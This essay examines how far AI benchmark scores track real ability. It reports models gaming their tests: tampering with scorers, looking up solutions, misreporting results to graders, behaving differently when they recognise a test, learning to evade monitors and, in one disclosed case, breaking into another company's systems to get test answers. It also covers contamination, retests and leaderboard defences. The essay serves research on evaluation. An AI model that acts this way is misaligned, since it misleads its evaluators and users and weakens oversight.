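In the disputes over SWE-bench, Chatbot Arena and ARC-AGI-3, people chose which model to enter, which harness to use and which score to publish. A model can also raise its own score while it takes the test. For example, a model asked to make a program faster may tamper with the speed measurement instead. This is called reward hacking, which means that a model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task. Developers have good reason to dislike it, because customers want programs that work.

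Reward hacking comes largely from the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, and an automatic checker often does the scoring. If the checker can't distinguish a program that works from one that merely passes the checks, training makes the model more likely to write both kinds.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a model tries to solve a problem honestly 99% of the time and succeeds in 20% of those attempts. The other 1% of the time, it takes a shortcut that always passes the check without solving the problem. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it scores, the odds of a shortcut grow fivefold per round, and after three rounds the model takes the shortcut 56% of the time. If honest attempts had succeeded 90% of the time, it would take the shortcut only 1.4% of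 the time after three rounds. Real training is more complicated, but we should expect more reward hacking when models train on tasks they can barely do.

An AI model can exploit a test without anyone intending it. The model gains nothing from its benchmark score, unlike a Chicago teacher who altered answer sheets knowing what she stood to gain. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by an American research organisation that tests AI models, suggests that models learn to cheat in training and then cheat on tests that resemble it. METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, and pays them more for better scores. It knew of only one case of a person cheating the way the models do, but people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

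Models can often recognize that a shortcut is not what the user wanted. After OpenAI's o3 proposed a shortcut, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably defended its shortcuts. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that the model's understanding makes no difference to measurement. It defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, because a score from an unintended solution may not reflect the skill being tested. Such solutions also make comparisons unfair to models that follow their instructions more closely.

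### The effect of reasoning training

The best evidence that training is responsible comes from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), which describes eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model has to complete a list of tasks, such as summarising articles, but one of the files is empty. The scoring checks only that every task has an answer in the right format, so a model can do well by inventing a summary for the empty file. In another, a customer service agent is supposed to give every customer a link for rating the conversation. The paper measures how much more often the agent left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. Schools and asylums practised the same kind of selection.

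They then compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was the first one after further training, mainly reinforcement learning on problems that require long written reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in settings without programming and 301%, to about four times the earlier rate, in settings with programming. Many of the training tasks for such models involve programming, so learned shortcuts would be most likely to reappear in those settings.

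Comparing a model with its own earlier version rules out many other explanations. But some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat, so part of the rise in cheating reflects greater ability rather than greater inclination.

It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more in general. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made "impossible" versions of common benchmarks that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. But in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports no clear trend with capability in its cybersecurity tests, although every model it checked tried to cheat. The institute suspects that the details of a developer's training matter more. Rogero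 (2026) also calls the evidence mixed in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### How often models cheat

METR published the first widely noticed figures on reward hacking, finding it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR mainly attributes the difference to the RE-Bench tasks letting the model see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may also have given the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used a different harness for them.

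Estimates for a single benchmark can differ even more. Cybench consists of security puzzles in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text, which is supposed to prove that it broke in. NIST reviewed the logs of agents (models that act through software tools) on Cybench and found cheating in 0.3% of the logs, according to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026). That study, by the security company Dreadnode, found far more.

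Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 of the Cybench puzzles, under three sets of instructions, and audited all 1,518 runs. With neutral instructions, the models passed 210 of 506 runs (41.5%), but they cheated in 78 of those passes (37.1%). Counting only the 132 clean passes lowers the average pass rate to 26.1%. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. The models usually cheated by looking up published solutions or by searching the test's own software for the answer.

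The corrected figure of 26.1% probably understates ability slightly, because it counts every cheated pass as a failure, and a model that looked up a solution might have found it unaided. Rerunning the test without internet access would measure ability better than subtracting the cheated passes.

Looking up the solutions is cheating by NIST's definition, even though Dreadnode's neutral instructions gave the models web search and did not forbid them to use it. A good security engineer would look for a published solution too, but the puzzles came from contests held between 2022 and 2024, and a model that can look up their solutions may still fail against a system nobody has written about.

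In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, published the widest range of results. For each of 20 models, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, while four models with downloadable weights had rates between 16.6% and 44.1%.

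With so few scenarios, small differences in score mean little. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, just below the 8.0% scored by Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But the gap between the top and the bottom of the ranking is far too large to be noise.

### Why the rates differ so much

Test designers can reduce exploitation by removing shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural-looking shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. Simple changes that closed off the shortcuts cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points (87.7%), from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models did just as well on the tasks. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder ones, as the way models are trained would suggest.

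Researchers also count different things as cheating. AISI counts only actions that are outside the task's scope or against its rules. METR counted runs in which o3 tried to read stored answers that did not exist, because METR suspected that training had taught o3 to do this. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, described by Faisal, an agent has to free up space in a shared file store and deletes a file that another team is using. That is careless and possibly harmful, but it has little to do with fooling a scorer. Gray Swan's rates therefore partly measure recklessness and are unsuitable for correcting benchmark scores.

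Even when auditors agree on a definition of cheating, their results depend on which runs they read. Dreadnode found attempts to cheat in 167 of 506 runs with neutral instructions (33.0%). Only 78 of these ended in a pass, so an audit of only the successful runs would have missed more than half. Kouremetis mentions an earlier audit of Cybench that examined only successful runs and found cheating in 3.4% of them. The equivalent figure for Dreadnode is 37.1%, which is 11 times as high. Differences in the models and their access to the web may explain part of this gap, and a less thorough audit may explain the rest.

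Auditors miss many cases of models exploiting tests. METR searched the same runs of an older model in two ways, by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another AI model read the transcripts. Staff then checked by hand whatever either method had flagged. Both methods found the same two cases, the AI reader found two more, and the inspection of high scores found one more, for a total of five. If the two methods had missed cases independently of each other, the best estimate of the true total would be about six. But both probably miss subtle cases, so the total could well be higher.

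AI judges have since become better at spotting cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming tasks that are easy to cheat on, found an AI judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. Adding hidden tests of the finished program caught little more. Asking models about their own cheating works badly. In AISI's experiments, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI instead used an AI monitor to count cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

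Instructions can make a large difference too. When Dreadnode added a few sentences that banned the shortcuts and threatened automatic failure, the share of runs with an attempt to cheat fell by about three-quarters, from 33.0% to 8.5%. Kouremetis stresses that eight of the 22 models still got some of their passes by cheating and that an anti-cheating instruction made matters worse for four models. METR had less success with o3 in 2025. On one task, telling the model not to cheat had almost no effect, and it planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs even when the instructions said that scientists would rely on the result.

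Cheating rates differ between models, and a single model's rate also varies between tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had the same rate, 4.1%, on Gray Swan's scenarios. On another benchmark still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, according to *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post by one of that benchmark's developers.

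Models may cheat less often in ordinary use than in experiments, because researchers who study cheating deliberately create opportunities for it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. The study counted only severe cases, so agents may not have been entirely honest in the other 98%. Rare cases can also be serious. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

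### When the test for cheating becomes a target

A low cheating rate is good advertising, particularly to companies that want to let agents work unsupervised, so Gray Swan's ranking gives developers a reason to lower the rate by whatever means they can. The models in the first ranking came out before it launched, so their developers could not have been aiming for a place in it, but they may do so next time. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

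The simplest way to reduce cheating is to monitor the model during training and penalise it whenever the monitor detects cheating. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs and the monitor catches 80% of these cases, all of them crude. If training eliminates everything the monitor can catch, the measured rate falls from 8% to zero, but the model still cheats in 2% of runs. This is an improvement, but the monitor cannot detect the remaining cheating. The outcome is worse if the penalties also push the model towards subtler methods. METR warns of this and cites experiments in which strong pressure taught models to evade the monitor. It suggests using the monitor to find and fix faults in the scoring instead of penalising the model.

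A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 took an obvious shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, the previous version, Fable 5.1, only went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 did exploit an unintended scoring flaw in a standard programming task. This suggests that the model has become better at avoiding obvious traps without becoming equally honest elsewhere. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, tested the added line in only one environment and calls the results very tentative.

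OpenAI researchers found a bias in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving a false purpose for the test made them substantially worse. The two studies are compatible, because peralice's added line also revealed what the benchmark measured. If that explains the difference, a test for cheating can err in either direction, depending on what the model thinks the test is for.

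Developers know about this problem but have not solved it. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits and judged that awareness of being in a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the company for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers don't know whether to adjust the audit's results up or down.

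Better graders will not help if people overrule them. When peralice first looked at the few runs in which graders had flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, the model's account was so convincing that the graders seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had reported.

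## How well do AI benchmark scores still track ability?

Auditors can remove passes obtained by cheating from a score only if they find them. A more direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether models score as well on them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet's labelled photographs and for CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

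The team that built a new ImageNet test had good reason to expect score inflation, because researchers had spent years tuning programs against the original pictures and keeping whatever raised the score. To make the new test as similar as possible to the old one, the team went back to Flickr, the original source, and considered only photographs uploaded at around the same time. They then hired workers through the same online marketplace to check the labels, using the original instructions.

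Every program did worse on the new pictures, losing 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet program dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss that Recht and colleagues compare to about five years of progress.

But the order of the programs hardly changed. AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 contest, came 64th on both versions of ImageNet. It trailed the old test's leader by 26.4 points on the old photographs and 28.2 on the new ones. In general, a one-point gain on the old version of a test went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new version of ImageNet and 1.7 on the new version of CIFAR-10. The later programs lost the least on the new tests, although they had been through the most tuning. They should have lost the most if researchers had mainly fitted their programs to particular pictures. In Texas, by contrast, less than half of the gains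 on the state reading test had appeared on the national one.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest of their new photographs, the programs scored almost the same as on the original test. So the 82.9% score depended partly on how the original photographs were chosen.

Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a much larger sample in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). They studied more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate program. During a contest, Kaggle publicly ranks entries on one part of the test data, and entrants can keep submitting new versions to improve their rank. Kaggle then picks the winner using a hidden part of the data, which entrants can't tune their programs against. Roelofs and colleagues found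 little evidence of substantial overfitting, meaning programs that did much better on the public part than on the hidden one.

The size of the tests is part of the reason. On a test of 10,000 photographs, luck typically moves the score of a program with 80% accuracy by 0.4 points, so the best score among 1,000 equally good programs would be only about 1.3 points above their true accuracy. On a test of 40 problems, luck typically moves the score of the same program by 6.3 points, and the best score among 27 equally good versions would be about 13 points too high. The gap is smaller if the versions tend to make the same mistakes. Still, several of today's hardest benchmarks have only a few dozen problems, so the reassuring results from 2019 may not apply to them.

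### A valid score and a valid ranking

A score is valid if a program would do about as well on similar material. For example, a program that scores 83% on ImageNet should correctly label about 83% of similar photographs. A ranking is valid if the programs keep their order on other tests of the same ability. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, programs kept their order but did not match their original scores, so only the ranking was valid.

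A ranking can stay accurate even when scores are heavily inflated, as long as every model's score rises by about the same amount. Uneven inflation is more harmful, even when it is small, because it changes which model comes first.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt sets out the critics' case against benchmarks, which includes gaming, narrow research goals and poor transfer to the real world. In an interview with Quanta Magazine in October 2026, he called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that they worked largely because their main scientific product is the ranking of models rather than the evaluation of any one of them. If better methods reliably finish above worse ones, researchers know which to build on, and the field can advance even if nobody knows quite what a score of 83% means.

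This explanation of how flawed tests could drive progress is convincing, but it defends benchmarks only as tools for researchers. A hospital deciding whether a program is accurate enough to read X-rays gets little help from knowing that the program beat four others, since all five may be unsafe.

Rankings also stop tracking ability when a test becomes too easy. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, or about 13 mistakes on a test of 10,000 digits. With so few mistakes, a few smudged digits can decide which methods rank highest.

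The organisers of the ImageNet contest also gave every contestant the same training photographs, so a higher score usually reflected a better method. Developers of language models choose their own training data and often keep it secret. If one model was trained on more material resembling a test than another was, its higher rank may reflect that extra training rather than greater ability.

### Fresh questions for language models

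Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) repeated the ImageNet experiment with language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The old test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style. They kept the new set, GSM1k, private.

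They took unusual care to make the two sets equally difficult. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Volunteers solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new problems may have been slightly easier.

Some models still did worse on the new problems, by up to 8%. Almost every version and size of the Phi and Mistral models scored lower. Models with larger drops tended to assign a higher probability to the text of the old problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. This relation explained only about a third of the variation, however. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did substantially worse on the new problems, which Hugh Zhang and colleagues treat as a case of Goodhart's law.

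The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored almost as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Their developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers favour the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't fall, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

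Even the inflated scores reflected a good deal of real ability. Microsoft's small Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model over 25 times its size. However, the ranking was less stable than on ImageNet, because a model that loses 8 points can drop below many rivals that lose none.

Test questions have since become harder to keep fresh, because a model that can search the web may find an answer that it never saw in training. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* cites a study in which some models' scores fell by 15% when researchers blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted some of the test data. The leaked fixes in SWE-bench Verified showed that leading models can memorise answers too.

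Games offer another kind of retest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game that is nearly a decade old and has been discussed at length online, and its sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the original's highest difficulty, where top human players win about 85%, and 35% at the sequel's, where top players win about 95%. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so Astra's two win rates are not directly comparable. But Astra won about a fifth as often as top players in the old game and more than a third as often in the new one, so its success in the old game can't have come only from having read about it.

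### Equal preparation before the test

A developer can also prepare a model for a benchmark without showing it any test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call any training that draws on knowledge of the test "training on the test task". For example, a developer may add exercises in the test's question-and-answer format, or choose the mixture of training data that produces the best benchmark scores. They don't consider such training malpractice. It resembles what Koretz calls reallocation and coaching, which can also be sensible teaching.

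To measure its effect, they tested 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, roughly when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. Because newer models also tend to be trained with more computing power, the researchers accounted for this by fitting the formula A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r. A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to train it, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. This lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

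They then gave every model the same extra training before the test, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K. Many of the older models improved greatly, some from the level of guessing, while the newer ones gained little. This left the newer models' lead too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also recreated the lead by giving the extra training to only some of the older models.

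A further experiment suggests that the newer models had learned the multiple-choice format more than they had memorised answers. On two other benchmarks, which had models complete a text, the newer models did no better than older ones. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models scored higher than the older ones.

Skill at answering multiple-choice questions is of little use outside an exam, so the 7 points on MMLU look like score inflation. Training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may teach a model some mathematics, so part of the 19 points on GSM8K may have been a real improvement, though the developers of the older models could have achieved it too.

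Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned equal preparation into a general method. They trained a separate copy of each of 61 models on the practice questions for each of 24 benchmarks, then ranked the models on the real tests. They explain the purpose on their leaderboard, *LM-Harmony*, by comparing a weaker student who crammed, whom ordinary benchmarks often favour, with a stronger one who "walked in underprepared".

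Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. Without preparation, the average τ was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put 24% of model pairs in opposite orders on average. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a τ of only 0.55. With equal preparation, the average τ rose to 0.76, which halved the disagreements to 12%, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

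Benchmarks often contradict one another more because models are unequally prepared for them than because the models have different strengths. When the models were equally prepared, a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. This factor was closely related to how much computing power had gone into each model.

The 24 benchmarks could agree and still all miss the same abilities, and most of them were multiple choice. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any test will rank the largest above the smallest. Leading models are far larger, and outsiders usually can't retrain them. The ranking after equal preparation, which reflects a model's potential, should matter more to a company that will adapt the model to its own work, while a company that will use the model as it comes should care more about how it performs without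 extra training.

Equal preparation also requires many practice questions, which don't exist for many tasks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers a partial solution, using reinforcement learning at test time to familiarise each model with the task without a separate set of practice questions. The method also brought the rankings on the two mathematics benchmarks into much closer agreement.

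The ranking of the leading models still depends on the subject. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra entered the index in first place with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering to Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern using its own 206 tasks from 11 fields. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall but was weak in software engineering. Leaks or luck on one test are unlikely to explain strengths and weaknesses that different organisations find with different questions.

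This is consistent with the finding of a single dominant factor. Across a wide range of models, general ability determines most of the order, but the leaders are so close in general ability that smaller differences between subjects determine which comes first. Language matters too. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) found that preferences between two models were much clearer within one language and type of task than in random groups of comparisons. A global average can therefore hide that one model is clearly better in Turkish and another in Portuguese.

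### Benchmarks and paid work

Most people who consult a leaderboard want a model to do work for them. In October 2026 Epoch AI published results from testing six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, had its own workspace and Google account, and attempted each task once without help.

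The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count such work as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of these tasks if a person had handed it in. The 35% that the models missed also tended to be the hard part. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the length limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

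Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard for employees.

The Remote Labor Index gives a more favourable picture. It contains 240 freelance projects, such as design and data work, that clients had paid professionals to do. People judge whether an AI agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. In November 2026, Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5.2 reported a score of 41.3%, which would be about 99 projects.

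Developers now advertise their scores on the Remote Labor Index, so this benchmark has become a target too. But developers can't easily raise their scores with formatting tricks, because a person compares the finished work with a professional's. A rise from six projects to about 99 is hard to explain without a large gain in ability.

The two results differ partly because the tasks do. A freelance client usually supplies a complete brief, while an employee has to know what colleagues will want and what the organisation already does. Epoch's trial is also biased against the models. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates this step. If researchers drop each task that models master, the remaining tasks will always make the models look unready. The trial covered only 11 tasks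 at one small organisation, so it gives a poor estimate of how much work AI can do, but it is still a good reason not to equate high benchmark scores with readiness for a job.

Programming tests give similar reason for caution. In September, Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reported that the best model, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts at tasks on real companies' private code, less than half the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public problems. Leaks may explain some of that gap, but the private tasks may simply be harder. There were also only ten private tasks, each attempted eight times. The 38.8% corresponds to 31 successes in 80 attempts, and repeating tasks doesn't make up for having so few.

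### Proofs that nobody could have leaked

AI has produced mathematical results that contamination cannot explain, because the answers did not exist beforehand. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) describes a 1,147-page AI-made proof in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, confirmed the result, and in November 2026 a group of physicists affirmed the version Lean had checked. The same month, a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day, according to *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

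Solving an open problem with a computer-checked proof is about as close as a test can come to measuring the ability itself. The check can mislead only if the theorem given to the proof checker differs from the one people care about, and experts can look for that. These results also agree with the benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly everything on the hardest level of FrontierMath, had already helped to solve long-open problems. Anyone who had dismissed such scores as the product of leaks and coaching would have badly underestimated what the models could do.

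However, the proofs show what AI can do at its best, not how often it succeeds, because companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely list the ones their models failed to solve. Benchmarks have faults, but their scores include the failures. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a model can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, while there is no such check for planning an experiment at Epoch.

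### Which inferences are safe

Rank is the safest conclusion to draw from benchmark scores, provided that the models took the test under the same conditions and the gap between them is large compared with chance variation. It is safer still if a second test of the same ability gives the same order. A lead of one or two points in a developer's own table rarely meets these conditions. Even a secure lead applies only to the subject tested, so the model with the best overall average may not be the best choice for a buyer who needs it for programming.

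When scores rise a great deal on several tests, including new ones, ability has almost certainly risen too. But the size of the rise is a poor measure of the rate of progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, after equal preparation, newer models were only modestly better for the computing power they used. Pass rates can also make steady progress look like a sudden leap followed by a plateau. Suppose the quality of an agent's projects follows a bell curve, and only those above a fixed standard pass. If the pass rate rises from 2.5% to 41.3%, average quality has improved by about 1.7 standard deviations. Another improvement of the same size would bring the pass rate to about 94%, and a third could add no more than 6 points.

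Absolute ability is harder to infer. A score of 90% means that a model answered 90% of a test's questions correctly under the test's conditions, and the result extends only to questions chosen in much the same way. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can measure general ability, because any test is a finite set of particular tasks. They compare benchmarks that claim to do so to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Combining many tests, as Epoch's index does, helps but does not produce a fixed unit of ability. GPT-6 Astra's score on that index rose from 166 when it was first listed to 169 by late October, presumably because Epoch had added results or adjusted the scale.

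Benchmark scores are least reliable as a guide to how useful a model will be at work. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high on the Remote Labor Index as Opus 5.5, which scored around 21%. Yet Mowshowitz thinks most people will notice no appreciable difference between them in everyday use, though he recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks. Scores also leave out much of what users care about, such as speed. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, Astra scored 72.6%, only about 7 points higher than its predecessor. But OpenAI estimated that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, and that may matter more to an office than the higher score.

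Reiter concludes that researchers should stop relying on benchmarks and measure the effect on real users, for example by testing whether programmers get more done with an AI tool. He is right for decisions about usefulness, although such experiments are slow and models change every few months. A benchmark can still narrow the choice to two or three models worth trying on the actual work.

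## What keeps a test useful once much depends on it?

A benchmark stays useful only while building a better model is the easiest way to raise the score. The usual protection is a held-out test set, whose questions the organiser keeps from developers so that models can't memorise the answers during training.

It is hard to keep a test completely secret and still use it on the models people care about most. ARC Prize's second benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, consists of puzzles in which the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes three sets of these puzzles. Anyone may train on the 400 public ones. Another 120 are fully private, and ARC Prize uses them to score the final entries in a contest whose entrants hand over their programs. OpenAI and Google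 won't hand over their best models, so ARC Prize has to test those by sending questions to the companies' servers. Instead of the fully private puzzles, it sends a separate set of 120 "semi-private" ones, which are unpublished but could leak.

Developers can also know what kind of questions a private set contains without seeing the questions themselves. Chollet and colleagues argue that the performance of the leading models of 2025 still depended on how well their training data covered a type of task, and that this led to new forms of contamination.

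Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, came out in November 2024. In May 2026 Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Outsiders had little chance of noticing the errors, since Epoch has published only 12 of the 338 problems.

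Anyone can check a public test, but it may take years before someone does. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, dates from 2020. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that in December 2026 two researchers at the University of Colorado ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions, examined 69 disputed ones and found the official answer wrong in 63.

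Secret questions tend to leak eventually, so some organisers keep replacing them. Every month, the benchmark LiveBench adds questions from recent sources, which a model trained earlier cannot have seen. But good questions are hard to write. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observes that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful tests (Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*).

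Renewing a test also makes its scores harder to compare over time. The testing company Artificial Analysis started with 70 research-level physics questions and removed 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If it can still solve the other 30, it would score about 84% on the full set.

### The Ladder

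Even if nobody leaks a question, developers can learn a little about a test's hidden answers each time a leaderboard shows them a score. Suppose a contest has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no questions and shows every entrant an exact score. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject enters 101 sheets of random answers, and each scores close to 50%. She reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then makes a final sheet from the majority answer to each question. On average, this sheet would score about 60%, or about 69% if she had started with 401 random sheets, but she would still score about 50% on new questions.

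In 2015 the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence called the Ladder. The operator of the leaderboard chooses a margin, such as one percentage point, and records the best score shown so far. The operator scores each new entry privately. If the entry beats the recorded best by more than the margin, the operator shows its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin, and records that as the new best. Otherwise the operator shows the old best again.

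The table follows six entries from one developer, with a margin of one point.

| Entry | Score on the hidden questions | Score it has to beat | Score the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3% | None | 71% |
| 2 | 71.8% | 72% | 71% |
| 3 | 70.2% | 72% | 71% |
| 4 | 72.4% | 72% | 72% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 73% | 72% |
| 6 | 74.2% | 73% | 74% |

The developer sees 71% for both its second and third entries, so it can't tell that one was better than the first and the other worse. The contestant with the random sheets needed this information. If her contest used a margin of five points, her first sheet would most likely show 50%, and fewer than one in a thousand later sheets would score above 55% by chance, so she wouldn't know which sheets to reverse.

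Starting from 50%, the score she sees can rise at most ten times, however many entries she sends, so she learns very little about the answers. Blum and Hardt proved that with a well-chosen margin, the error in the best score shown grows no faster than the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, where *k* is the number of entries and *n* the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, going from 100 entries to 1,000 raises this limit by only about 6%. On a leaderboard that shows exact scores, the unearned gain can grow with the square root of *k*/*n*, so sending ten times as many entries can roughly triple it.

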